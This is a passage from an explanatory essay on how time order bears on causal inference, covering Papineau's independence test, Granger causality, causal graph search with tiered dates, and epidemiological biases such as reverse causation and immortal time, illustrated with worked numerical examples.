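The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent of one another. The numbers a and b give the strength of each influence. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both be 1, so that H = W + A + N₃. We can then rewrite the equations with blood pressure first:

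- H = M₁, where M₁ = N₁ + N₂ + N₃
- W = H + M₂, where M₂ = −N₂ − N₃
- A = H + M₃, where M₃ = −N₁ − N₃

The rewritten equations are true whenever the original ones are, but their noise terms are not independent. M₁ and M₂ both contain N₂ and N₃, with opposite signs, so when one is high the other tends to be low. M₂ and M₃ also share N₃. If each original noise term has variance 1, the correlation is about −0.82 between M₁ and M₂ and 0.5 between M₂ and M₃. By Papineau's test, hypertension is therefore the effect.

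### Variables that show no direction

The test does not always give a single answer. Suppose that Y = X + N, where X and N are independent, each has a variance of 1, and both are Gaussian, meaning that their values follow a bell curve. Here X is the cause. The obvious way to reverse the equation is to write X = Y − N, and this fails the test because N is part of Y. But we can also write

X = 0.5Y + M, where M = 0.5X − 0.5N.

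The covariance of M and Y is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Because both are sums of the same independent Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies that they are independent. The reversed equation therefore passes the test as well as the original does, and no amount of data on X and Y alone could show which is the cause.

This result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that X and N are each set to 1 or −1 by a separate toss of a fair coin, so that Y is 2, 0 or −2. M is still uncorrelated with Y, but the reversed equation fails because M is not independent of Y. M is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0.

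But Papineau allows laws of any form, so we can reverse the coin case too. Let the noise M now be the toss of a new coin, independent of Y. Set X to 1 if Y is 2, to −1 if Y is −2, and to M if Y is 0. This gives the right probability for every combination of X and Y. So the test alone can't define causal direction, even when the variables don't follow bell curves.

Papineau would exclude unwanted orderings whose equations are not genuine laws, ignore the distinction between large-scale and microscopic quantities, or cannot fit into larger systems of equations that pass the test. His earlier draft calls this last requirement expandability. The first objection seems fair for the new coin, since nothing in the original process corresponds to it when Y is 2 or −2.

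To see how expandability works, suppose that all the quantities in the hypertension example are Gaussian, with a and b equal to 1 and noise variances of 1. Weight and blood pressure alone show no direction. When we add anxiety, which is correlated with blood pressure but not with weight, the original equations pass the test. An ordering that puts blood pressure first can pass too:

- H = noise
- W = H/3 + noise
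- A = 0.5H − 0.5W + noise

On this ordering, high blood pressure would make people heavier and more anxious, and the extra weight would make them calmer by exactly enough to leave weight and anxiety uncorrelated. Papineau rejects any ordering that needs this kind of cancellation if another ordering fits the same facts without it.

This is a reasonable answer for blood pressure, where there are plenty of other variables to add. As a definition of causation, it depends on there always being one more variable that settles the direction. Critics have imagined a world containing only two hard balls, one of which strikes the other and makes it move. Papineau replies that causation in such a world is conceivable but not really possible. Many philosophers will find this hard to believe. Hume's definition easily identifies the cause in this world, because one ball moves before the other.

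### Entropy and laws without a direction

The basic laws of physics are the same, or very nearly the same, in both directions of time. A film of two molecules colliding would look just as lawful played backwards. Nothing in the laws seems to make one event the cause and the other the effect.

Papineau accepts this and concludes that causation exists only where there are large-scale patterns. He compares causation to the increase of entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same on a large scale. When someone pours milk into coffee, the milk spreads out and entropy rises. The standard explanation combines deterministic laws with starting conditions in which the molecules move independently. If the process ran in reverse, each molecule would still obey the laws, but their starting motions would have to match in extraordinary detail. Reversing the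 hypertension equations also turned independent inputs into dependent ones. Since processes that increase entropy are everywhere, Papineau thinks systems of equations with independent noise terms are common too.

Gijsbers objects to attempts to explain both time and causation by entropy. "The direction of increasing entropy", he says, just means the direction of time in which entropy increases. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define time itself. But we can assume that events lie in an order, as houses lie along a street, without assuming which end comes first. We could then use entropy to identify the earlier end.

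It is harder to explain why the inputs are independent at the earlier end but not at the later one. The laws do not require this, and Price has argued that assuming it about the past but not the future is a double standard. One possible explanation is that the universe had an orderly beginning, as Loewer proposes.

Papineau suggested another explanation in his draft, based on the assumption that noise terms come from quantum processes whose outcomes are not settled in advance. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome occurs, each on its own branch of reality. An outcome on only one branch could not influence events from before the split, because all the branches share that past. Causes would therefore have to come before their effects. On other interpretations, he thought, we could rule out influence on earlier events only by assuming what we were trying to explain.

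His explanation of why causes come first therefore depends on a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics. Hume needs no explanation, because he defines a cause as something that comes before its effect. But his definition does not explain why people can ring a doorbell to produce a later sound, while nobody has found a way to produce an earlier one.

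## Time order in statistical searches for causes

Philosophers disagree about why causes come first, but economists and epidemiologists usually assume that they do. On that assumption, the dates in a dataset rule out some explanations of a correlation. Statisticians use these dates mainly to test whether one series of measurements helps to forecast another, and to search for the causal graphs that fit a whole set of correlations.

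### Forecasting as a test of causation

The Welsh-born economist Clive Granger turned temporal priority into a statistical test, using a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined a cause as something that improves forecasts. Let U be all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and let σ²(Y | U) be the variance of the error in the best forecast of Y from U. Then X causes Y if

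σ²(Y | U) < σ²(Y | U without the series X).

If Y also causes X in this sense, there is feedback between them. Granger said that his theory relies "entirely on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past". His U closely resembles I. J. Good's state of the universe just before the cause, but Granger left open how the two theories were related.

In 1980 Granger replaced the error variance with the whole probability distribution. X now causes Y if leaving out X changes the probability that the next value of Y falls in some range. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, lists the three axioms behind this version:

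- The past and present may cause the future, but the future cannot cause the past.
- The available information contains nothing redundant. If a dataset gave temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, dropping either would never make a forecast worse, so neither would count as a cause.
- Causal relationships keep the same direction over time.

The third axiom is doubtful in economics. Hendry (2017), in *Granger Causality*, points out that movements of money determined interest rates under the gold standard, but under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect flows of money.

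Nobody has all the information in the universe, so researchers test a narrower claim with a regression:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₘYₜ₋ₘ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₘXₜ₋ₘ + error.

Researchers choose the number of past steps, m, and estimate the coefficients from the data. If X does not help to forecast Y, all the b coefficients are zero. If the data make that implausible, researchers say that X Granger-causes Y. They then swap X and Y and repeat the test.

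This regression detects only straight-line relationships. Suppose Y is the square of the previous value of X, and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. Y then depends completely on X, but the test will tend to miss the relationship. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, avoided this limitation by using conditional independence. On his definition, X does not cause Y if Y is independent of the past of X, given the past of Y.

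### How the test differs from Suppes and Hume

Like Suppes, Granger requires a cause to come before its effect, but he requires it only to change the effect's probability, not to raise it. Suppes and Granger also disagree about intermediate causes. Maziarz gives the example of a sales tax that affects demand, which affects national income. Suppose each step takes three months. Once we know last quarter's demand, the tax rate from the quarter before that does not improve the forecast of income, so the tax does not cause the change in income by Granger's definition. It does by Suppes's definition, because only events before the tax change could show that the tax is a spurious cause.

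Maziarz regards this as a failure of Granger's method. The problem is less serious if we read "Granger-causes" as "directly causes, relative to the series in the dataset". If nobody had measured demand, a regression with at least two past time steps could detect the effect of the tax.

Granger kept only Hume's condition of temporal priority unchanged. His definition does not require contiguity, because a cause may improve forecasts many steps ahead even if the data record nothing in between. It replaces constant conjunction with the requirement that the cause improve forecasts of the effect.

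### Gloves and burst pipes

A series can improve forecasts of another without affecting it. Suppose that Z is unexpected cold on a given day, X is sales of gloves and Y is insurance claims for burst pipes, each measured as a difference from its average. People buy gloves the day after a cold day and claim for burst pipes the day after that:

- Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + noise
- Yₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + noise

The cold on one day is unrelated to the cold on any other, and Z and both noise terms each have a variance of 1. Past claims therefore don't help forecast today's claims, and the forecast's error variance is 1 + 1 = 2. Yesterday's glove sales do help, because they and today's claims depend on the same day's cold. The best estimate of that day's cold is half of yesterday's glove sales. This estimate has an error variance of 0.5, which reduces the error variance for claims to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

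| Past values used to forecast claims | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2 |
| Claims and glove sales | 1.5 |
| Claims and cold | 1 |
| Claims, cold and glove sales | 1 |

Glove sales Granger-cause burst pipes in a dataset that leaves out temperature, although giving away gloves would not burst any pipes. Once temperature is included, glove sales no longer improve the prediction of burst pipes. Maziarz reports simulations by the economist Christopher Sims in which a common cause more often made each series seem to cause the other, and suggests treating two-way results as a warning sign. The glove example would not show this sign, because claims for burst pipes respond to the cold later than glove sales do, so the test gives a positive result in only one direction.

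Glove sales can still pass the test if the common cause is measured with error. If the thermometer adds an error with a variance of 1, the forecast error variance for claims is 1.5 using the thermometer alone and 1.33 using glove sales as well. Granger discussed a similar case, with two noisy readings of a series that drives a third. By his definition, both readings cause the third series, because dropping either one makes the forecast worse, but he wrote that neither does once both are in the dataset.

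Something similar may have happened with money and national income. According to *Causality and probability*, Sims found in 1972 that the money supply Granger-caused US national product, but not the reverse. He used only those two series. When he later added prices and interest rates and used more past values, the result disappeared, and money accounted for only 4% of the variance in national product.

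Even a correct forecasting result may be no guide to policy. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* notes that if money Granger-causes national product, it does not follow that the Federal Reserve can steer the economy by changing the money supply. Koutsoyiannis, Onof and colleagues, in *Revisiting causality using stochastics*, argue that the test detects only correlation and endorse a proposal to call it "Granger prediction". Their criticism is fair to the regression but applies less well to Granger's original definition, which requires X to improve forecasts even when we already know everything else.

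Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) studied whether advertising affects consumption or the reverse, and recommended judging models by how well they forecast data not used to build them. This guards against patterns that arose by chance. It would not reveal that glove sales don't cause burst pipes, because the sales would keep forecasting burst pipes as long as people bought gloves in cold weather.

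### Anticipation

People often act on their expectations, so the effects of an expectation can come before the expected event. For example, shops sell Christmas cards before Christmas. In a regression on monthly data with only three past months, card sales would help to forecast Christmas and so wrongly appear to cause it. Including the past twelve months corrects this, because last Christmas is then enough to predict the next one. Granger excluded events like this from his theory anyway, saying that a series perfectly predictable from its own past has no other causes in his sense.

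Other kinds of anticipation are harder to deal with. Maziarz describes companies that foresee inflation and buy supplies before prices rise. Their purchases then help to forecast inflation, so the test suggests that buying supplies causes it. He says this would contradict Granger's axiom that the future cannot cause the past. Hendry gives a better account, in which expectations come from past information, so the companies are responding to something that has already happened. If they noticed a poor harvest, for example, the harvest is a common cause of their purchases and the later inflation, just as the cold was a common cause of glove sales and burst pipes.

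One remedy is to measure expectations and include them in the regression, but this is difficult in practice. Maziarz describes a study that used a University of Michigan survey asking people whether they thought prices would rise, fall or stay the same. The researcher had to convert the answers into numbers, and counted "a little higher" as a rise of 2%. The wording and frequency of the survey also changed during the study period.

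### Long intervals and effects within one step

Suppose advertising raises sales a week later, but a company records both only once a quarter. Most of the effect then falls in the same quarter as its cause. If this quarter's advertising is unrelated to last quarter's, past advertising may hardly help to forecast sales, and the test can miss a real cause. Maziarz cites Roderick McCrorie and Marcus Chambers, who found that sampling economic data too rarely can also make a one-way influence look like influence in both directions.

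Granger thought many apparently simultaneous effects would disappear if economists measured more often. *Causality and probability* gives Kevin Hoover's reply that some quantities make no sense over very short intervals. A country produces little in the middle of the night, but it would be silly to say that its national product collapses every evening and recovers every morning.

Another remedy is to assume a causal order within each time step. For example, economists who use regressions with several time series may assume that interest rates affect prices within a quarter but not the reverse. *Causality in Economics and Econometrics* (Hoover, 2006) explains that Sims at first treated the choice of order as unimportant, until critics showed that his conclusions depended on it. Economic theory usually gives only weak support for one order over another.

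Hoover prefers to look for outside changes, an approach he takes from the economist Herbert Simon. If a change in policy alters how a central bank sets interest rates, and prices then behave differently, this suggests that interest rates affect prices. The evidence comes from something like an intervention, so Hoover does not need to establish from the quarterly data whether interest rates or prices moved first.

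More frequent measurement would not help detect a cause whose influence somebody cancels. In Hoover's example, a helmsman keeps a ship on a straight course in heavy seas by turning the rudder to offset each wave. The rudder steers the ship, but someone who cannot see the waves learns nothing about the ship's course from the rudder's position. This is a failure of faithfulness, which the helmsman causes on purpose. Hoover says the same pattern is common in economic models of optimal control.

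### Graphs that fit the same data

Causal graph search considers many variables together. Suppose that a study records whether mothers smoked during pregnancy (X), their children's birth weight (Y) and the children's weight at age five (Z). All three are correlated, but among children with the same birth weight, smoking and later weight are independent. Three graphs imply this pattern:

- X → Y → Z: smoking affects birth weight, which affects later weight.
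- X ← Y ← Z: later weight affects birth weight, which affects smoking.
- X ← Y → Z: birth weight affects both smoking and later weight.

No amount of data on independence alone can distinguish these graphs. The fourth way to direct the two links, X → Y ← Z, implies that X and Z are independent until we hold Y fixed, which is the opposite of what the study found.

The second and third graphs are clearly wrong, because mothers smoked before their children were born. Knowing that X comes before Y is enough to leave only the first graph, since both of the others contain an arrow from Y to X. Knowing only that Y comes before Z would leave two graphs.

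The PC algorithm, a standard search method named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works without dates. Hoover describes its steps:

1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or with one or more of the other variables held fixed.
3. Find cases in which A and B have no link but both have a link to C. If holding C fixed makes A and B dependent, draw arrows from both into C.
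4. Work out which other directions follow. If there is an arrow from A to C, and C has a link to B but A does not, the arrow must run from C to B, because otherwise step 3 would have found two arrows into C.

Links that remain undirected could run in either direction. In simulations by Selva Demiralp and Hoover, the algorithm was good at finding which variables were linked, but only moderately good at directing the links, and then only when the effects were strong enough.

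If no common cause is missing, and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, all graphs that imply the same independencies have the same links and differ only in the direction of some arrows. A complete time order fixes the direction of every link, so only one graph remains, as in Pearl's theorem. This requires the recorded order to be the real one, and in medical studies it may not be.

### Why dates do not reveal a hidden common cause

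As in the barometer case, dates cannot make up for an unmeasured common cause, and they can even introduce an error. If we have data on glove sales and burst pipes but not on temperature, a search without dates leaves the link between them undirected. With dates, the search draws an arrow from glove sales to burst pipes, which wrongly implies that the sales cause the bursts.

Some search methods allow for hidden common causes. Using them, a researcher could conclude only that burst pipes do not cause earlier glove sales. Glove sales might cause burst pipes, or something else might cause both.

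A third variable can sometimes settle this. Suppose some hidden factor, such as the mother's diet, raised both birth weight and weight at age five. If smoking lowers birth weight, a smoker's child who weighed as much at birth as a non-smoker's child probably had a mother who ate better. That child should tend to be heavier at five, so among children with the same birth weight, smoking would be correlated with weight at five. The imagined study found no such correlation, which is evidence against the hidden factor unless some other influence exactly cancelled the correlation.

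We need time order to rule out the possibility that birth weight affected whether the mother smoked, but time order alone does not rule out the hidden factor. For that, we also need the independence that the study found, and the faithfulness assumption to interpret it.

### Variables grouped by period

Researchers rarely know the complete time order of their variables. A cohort study, which follows the same people for years, may measure twenty variables at birth and another twenty at age five. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, worked out how much such partial information adds. They assign each variable to a period, or tier, and forbid causal arrows from later periods to earlier ones. Any link between variables in different periods then has a known direction, while the direction of links within a period may remain unknown.

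The dates can also settle the direction of some links within a period, by the reasoning in the algorithm's fourth step. In one example, seven variables fall into three periods and have seven links. The independencies settle the direction of two links. The periods settle two more, and the directions of another two follow from those. Only the link between the two variables in the first period remains undirected.

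Separating the earliest variables helps most, because their arrows can determine the direction of many later arrows. Using the same seven variables, Bang and Didelez show that dividing them into two periods can be more informative than dividing them into four, if the two-period division separates variables at the start that the four-period division groups together. Similarly, in the smoking example, knowing that smoking came before birth weight settled the direction of both links.

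Bang and Didelez also generated 6,000 random graphs with 25 variables each, half of them with many links and half with few. They compared a complete order with four partial ones, which were either simple or detailed and covered either early or late variables. The complete order directed the most additional links. Information about early variables helped more than equally detailed information about late ones, and in graphs with many links it could help more even when it was less detailed. Dates added more in graphs with few links. Because Bang and Didelez worked from the true independencies of each graph, these results show how much dates can add to a search that makes no other mistakes, but not how often a search with real data goes wrong.

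*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025), which applies periods to searches that score whole graphs, notes that periods do not change which variables are linked. This is true when the correct independencies are known, but independence tests on finite samples make errors. A search that uses the periods from the start can avoid some errors. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) contrasts this approach with imposing the periods only on the finished graph.

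Suppose that a study measures five variables in each of four periods, and we want to know whether two variables from the first period are directly linked. A search that ignores dates may hold fixed any set of up to two of the other 18 variables, which makes 172 possible tests. But if the two variables have no direct link, we never need to hold later variables fixed to show that they are independent. That leaves only the three other variables from the first period and seven tests, so the search has fewer chances to remove a real link by mistake.

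Petersen and colleagues applied a causal search that groups variables into periods to life-course data in 2021, and Foraita and colleagues followed in 2022 with a study of obesity in European children. Bang and Didelez discuss a simplified graph based on the second study. Dividing its variables into early life and childhood directed only two links that the independencies had not already directed. If the researchers had also put the mother's age first and smoking in pregnancy second, they could have directed the whole graph without deciding whether the length of the pregnancy comes before birth weight, both of which become definite at birth. If experts disagree about an order, researchers can put the disputed variables in the same period and use the data to direct the links between them where possible.

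Hidden common causes remain a difficulty for searches that group variables by period. Bang and Didelez report that earlier work had shown how to draw every available conclusion when hidden causes are possible, but only if none of them affects variables in different periods. They say this assumption is often implausible. It would exclude, for example, a gene that affects both birth weight and weight at age five. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) covers searches that allow hidden variables, including those that combine datasets sharing only some variables. According to the paper, adding known directions to the output of such a search may produce a graph that misrepresents the remaining possibilities.

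### Graph search in time series

The same methods work for time series if each variable at each date is treated as a separate variable, so that Monday's glove sales and Tuesday's glove sales appear separately in the graph. Every link between different dates runs forward in time, and only links within one date can have an undetermined direction. Norman Swanson and Granger used this approach in 1997 to study effects within a single date. They first used regressions to remove the influence of the past from each series, then searched for a graph among the remaining errors. This can reduce the need to assume an order among the variables within each date.

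Granger's test is also hard to apply to many series at once. With 50 monthly series and 12 past months of each, the regression for a single series has 600 coefficients, as many as there are months in fifty years of data. Jakob Runge and colleagues published an easier method in 2019. Researchers first select, for each series, the few past values that still matter once others are known. They then test each possible link while holding only those values fixed. In the example of the burst pipes, they would select the cold two days earlier and find that glove sales add nothing. If nobody had recorded the cold, they would make the same mistake as with Granger's test.

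A cohort study compares many people, but a time series usually follows a single country, patient or climate. Bang and Didelez note that researchers therefore add assumptions, such as that the same arrows hold at every date or change only slowly, and that influences last for a limited number of time steps. The first assumption plays the same role as constant conjunction in Hume's theory, because it lets researchers treat each month as another case of the same kind. It fails, for example, when a country leaves the gold standard, and a search that combines the years before and after may find arrows that existed in neither period.

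## Time order in the design of studies

Researchers who use forecasting tests and graph searches take the dates in a dataset as given. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, also have to ask whether those dates belong to the right events. In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The fourth was temporality, or "which is the cart and which the horse?" If workers in some trade have more tuberculosis, the work may be exposing them to it. But people prone to tuberculosis may also choose that trade, and some may have caught the disease before they started.

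Hill gave temporality no special status. He wrote that none of his nine considerations could be "required as a sine qua non", and he thought the problem of time order "may not arise often". Later epidemiologists treated temporality as the exception. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call it "inarguable" and raise objections to the other eight. Columbia University's *Problems with using criteria for casual inference*, a teaching page adapted from Rothman, describes it as widely thought to be the only true criterion, though hard to establish. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026) wrongly attributes this view to Hill.

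Rothman and Greenland trace lists like Hill's back through Mill to Hume's rules, and like Hume they include time order in the definition of a cause. They define a cause of a case of disease as something that preceded it and without which it would not have occurred when it did. Temporality is inarguable partly because of this definition. They add that a reversed order rules out causation only in the cases where it occurs. If a man had lung cancer before he smoked, smoking did not cause his cancer, but it may still cause other people's.

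### When a disease begins and when somebody records it

A diagnosis can come long after the disease begins. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give the example of alcohol and tuberculosis. Drinking may weaken the immune system and so lead to active tuberculosis. But someone with undiagnosed tuberculosis may also become isolated because of the disease and start to drink. The records would then show the drinking first and the diagnosis second, although the disease came before both. With older medical records, researchers can check whether earlier tuberculosis predicts drinking, and whether drinking still predicts later cases when they hold earlier tuberculosis fixed.

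An exposure can also change the date of a diagnosis without affecting the disease. Women who took oestrogen after the menopause had far more recorded cancers of the womb lining than other women. Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein suggested in 1978 that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to their doctors, who then found existing cancers earlier. If so, the association should be strongest among new users, because the bleeding tends to start soon after treatment begins. Rothman and Greenland report that the association was equally strong in short-term and long-term users, and conclude that early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. This result counts against Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation, but it does not quite match the causal explanation either, which predicted that risk would rise with longer use.

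### Body weight and dementia

Studies of weight and dementia have given conflicting results. In *Body mass index and risk of dementia*, Kivimäki, Luukkonen and colleagues (2018) suspected that reverse causation explained the conflict. Dementia can develop for 20 to 30 years before diagnosis, and people often lose weight during that time. Low weight could then look like a cause of dementia when it is an early effect.

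Kivimäki and colleagues combined 39 studies that had recorded the body mass index (BMI) of 1,349,857 people without diagnosed dementia. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so for someone 1.75 metres tall, five BMI points are about 15 kilograms. Over the following years, 6,894 participants developed dementia. The hazard ratio compares the rates at which new cases appear, so a ratio of 0.87 means a rate 13% lower. Overall, the hazard ratio for each extra five BMI points was 0.87, as if extra weight protected people. The picture changed when the researchers separated the cases by the time since they had recorded BMI:

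| Time from BMI record to dementia | Hazard ratio per 5 BMI points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 0.71 | 0.66–0.77 |
| 10 to 20 years | 0.94 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Over 20 years | 1.16 | 1.05–1.27 |

In every row, BMI was recorded before the diagnosis, so a researcher who checked only the recorded order would have accepted all three results. Leaving out the early years of follow-up produced the same shift, with the hazard ratio rising from 0.87 with all years included to 0.99 without the first ten years and 1.16 without the first twenty. *Cardiometabolic factors and risk of dementia in people with type 2 diabetes* reports a similar reversal among patients in England. Compared with a BMI under 25, a BMI of 30 or more was associated with a 32% lower risk of dementia in people with less than five years of follow-up, but a 43% higher risk in those with ten years or more.

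Reverse causation is a good explanation of this pattern, but not the only one. People who developed dementia more than twenty years after entering the study were also younger at entry, at 58 on average, compared with 69 for all the dementia cases. Perhaps extra weight is harmful in middle age and protective in old age. But smaller studies that measured the same people repeatedly support Kivimäki and colleagues' explanation. In one study of 2,000 men, those who later developed dementia lost weight in old age and ended up lighter than the others.

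A longer gap makes reverse causation less likely, but it does not rule out common causes. Poverty in childhood, for example, could affect both weight at 50 and dementia at 80. Adjusting for education, smoking, heart disease, stroke and diabetes hardly changed the result for the longest follow-up, which suggests that these factors do not explain it, but common causes that these measurements do not capture still could.

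### How a useless drug can seem to save lives

Researchers can also get the time order wrong when they sort patients into groups. Suppose that 1,000 people fall ill and 200 of them die before a new drug can start. Half of the 800 survivors then take the drug. It has no effect, and 25% of each half later die. Someone who goes through the records and compares everyone who took the drug with everyone who did not will find this:

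| | Patients | Early deaths | Later deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 400 | 0 | 100 | 100 (25%) |
| Did not take it | 600 | 200 | 100 | 300 (50%) |

A drug can appear to halve the death rate when a study counts patients as treated only if they live long enough to take it. Epidemiologists call the wait before treatment immortal time, because nobody who ends up in the treated group can die during it. Patients who die while waiting all count as untreated, including those who would have taken the drug.

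Everyone who took the drug did so before dying, so the treatment meets Hume's condition of temporal priority in each case. The mistake was to count deaths from the start of the illness while grouping patients by whether they later took the drug. Patients had to live long enough to take the drug, and the comparison wrongly counts that earlier survival as a benefit of the treatment.

The same thing would happen if someone compared the lifespans of Nobel Prize winners with those of other scientists, since a scientist has to live long enough to win. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* points out that researchers cannot avoid this by sorting scientists into winners and non-winners on the day they published their discoveries, because nobody had yet won a prize for that work.

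### Designing the study like a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers check a patient's eligibility, assign a treatment and start counting outcomes at practically the same moment, called time zero. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, recommend copying this timing in studies without randomisation. Researchers first describe the trial they would ideally run, called the target trial, and then use existing records to imitate it as closely as they can.

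In the drug example, time zero could be the day the drug becomes available. The 800 survivors are then eligible, 400 start the drug that day, and 25% of each group die. The 200 early deaths count toward neither group.

But a doctor may want to know whether newly ill patients should plan to take the drug. That puts time zero at the start of the illness, when nobody has taken it yet and every patient's record fits both plans. Hansford and colleagues describe a method for such cases, which works like this in the example:

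1. **Copy every record.** One copy of each of the 1,000 patients goes into a group that plans to take the drug, and the other into a group that plans not to. The 200 early deaths now appear in both groups.
2. **Remove copies that depart from the plan.** When the drug becomes available, the 400 survivors who do not take it leave the first group, and the 400 who do take it leave the second.
3. **Reweight those who remain.** Each remaining survivor counts twice, to stand in for someone removed.

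Each group then has 200 early deaths and 2 × 100 later ones, or 400 deaths among 1,000 patients (40%), so the apparent benefit disappears. Counting survivors twice is fair only if those who took the drug were otherwise like those who did not. If they differed, the weights would have to account for the differences.

The correction can be as large in real data as in the invented case. Hansford and colleagues describe work by Kuehne and colleagues, who estimated the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. An analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would mean the treatment cut the rate of bad outcomes by almost half. Emulating a trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the results of an actual trial.

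The error can also make a treatment look harmful. Patients who die early have short courses of chemotherapy, so grouping patients by length of treatment makes short courses look dangerous. In a colon cancer study by Boyne and colleagues, this approach gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 for shorter treatment. An emulation gave 0.96, the same as a large randomised trial. The exact match was partly luck, since the emulation's confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14.

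Starting follow-up after treatment has begun causes a different problem. A 1996 observational study compared women already taking hormone therapy with women who were not, and found less heart disease among the users. A later randomised trial found that the therapy increased the risk. The 1996 comparison was less likely to include women whom the therapy had harmed soon after they started it. When Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2008, comparing women who had just started the therapy with women who had not, they also found an increased risk.

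Hansford and colleagues report that over 75% of the 200 observational drug studies in one survey had at least one avoidable bias of this sort. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) gives 70% for what appears to be the same survey. It also introduces TARGET, a checklist of 21 items that researchers should report when they emulate a trial. The journal *PLOS Medicine* now asks new submissions to follow it (Lumbard, 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). The checklist helps readers see what researchers did, but a study can report all 21 items and still be badly designed.

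Recent guidance for particular fields is more specific. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* (2026) recommends that researchers decide who is eligible using only information available by the time of treatment. For instance, a study comparing two types of hip replacement can use the day of the operation as time zero if its question is about patients who go on to have one of the two.

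### Tests that use the future

If causes always come before their effects, an exposure that occurs after an outcome cannot have caused it. Researchers can use this to check their methods. They replace the exposure they are studying with one that occurs after the outcome, and if this later exposure also seems to have an effect, they know that their method can find effects where there are none.

Rothstein, in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, applied such a test to three statistical models that researchers use to estimate how much each teacher improves test scores. In data from North Carolina, all three models implied that fifth-grade teachers had large effects on how much their students had learned in fourth grade. The likely explanation is that schools consider children's past results when assigning them to classes.

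*Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* shows that the test can produce large "effects" of future teachers even when schools assign children to classes at random. The test can also reveal that schools sort children, but such sorting does not always bias estimates of teachers' effects.

*Prenatal maternal stress* (2025) makes a similar comparison. If stress during pregnancy harms a child's development, it should be more strongly related to the child's outcomes than stress that comes after them. But stressful events and relationship problems were about as strongly related to children's outcomes when researchers measured these stressors after the outcomes as when they measured them before. This suggests that something lasting, such as money trouble or inherited traits, affects both the mother's stress and the child.

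There are at least two other possibilities. A child's difficulties can strain the parents' relationship, so the outcome may have caused some of the later stress. Or a mother who reports relationship problems when her child is five may have had the same problems while pregnant, in which case the later report partly measures the earlier exposure. Controlling for the earlier stress would help with this second problem, if researchers measured it well.

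Studies of air pollution and mortality avoid one of these problems, because a person's death does not change the air afterwards. *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US* compares pollution around the day someone died with pollution on the same weekday in other weeks of that month. As a check, it also tests whether pollution after the death predicts deaths once earlier pollution is held fixed. If it does, the reason may be something that affects both pollution and deaths, such as the weather.

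A failed test does not show that the original exposure had no effect, because a lasting common cause will make later stress predict earlier outcomes even if stress in pregnancy also does harm. *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error* explains that researchers should therefore compare the two associations, and that a much larger one for the original exposure is evidence of an effect. This comparison works only if the same hidden factors influence both exposures. For the same reason, a passed test does not rule out a common cause that had faded by the time of the later exposure.

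Researchers who study policies use the years before a policy in much the same way. Suppose that some towns ban smoking in public places at the start of 2020, and that hospitals record these numbers of heart attacks per 100,000 people:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the ban | 220 | 210 | 200 |
| Other towns | 210 | 210 | 210 |

From 2019 to 2020, heart attacks fell by 10 per 100,000 in the towns with the ban and did not fall elsewhere. The ban may not explain this difference, because the towns that adopted it had the same fall a year earlier, when there was no ban. Whatever caused the earlier fall may have continued.

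Fine-particle pollution and life expectancy could both rise for years in many countries, as sea levels and bread prices do in Sober's example, and pollution would then seem to lengthen life. *Paradoxical PM2.5-longevity estimates in global country panels* (2026) recommends that researchers examine each country's own trend and test whether future pollution appears to affect present life expectancy.

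People may also anticipate a policy, as companies may anticipate inflation. If a government announces in January that a cigarette tax will start in June, smokers may stock up in May. Researchers can deal with this by comparing trends from before the announcement, if they know when people first heard about the plan. Even if the groups' trends match before a policy, they might have diverged afterwards without it. If the towns with the ban had also opened new heart clinics in 2020, researchers could not have detected this from the earlier figures.

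### What randomisation adds

A comparison can mislead even when every date is correct. Suppose the useless drug in the earlier example is available from the start, so that each patient either takes it on the first day or never does. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 are frail and 500 are robust, and 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones die. If doctors worry about side effects and give the drug only to robust patients, the death rate is 20% with the drug and 60% without it. This difference appears even though there is no immortal time and treatment comes before every death.

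Now suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Each group will have about 250 frail and 250 robust patients, and about 150 + 50 = 200 of its 500 members, or 40%, will die. The toss balances the groups even if nobody has recorded who is frail or thought of frailty at all. It also comes close to meeting Woodward's conditions for an intervention, since it decides who takes the drug and nothing about the patients affects how the coin lands.

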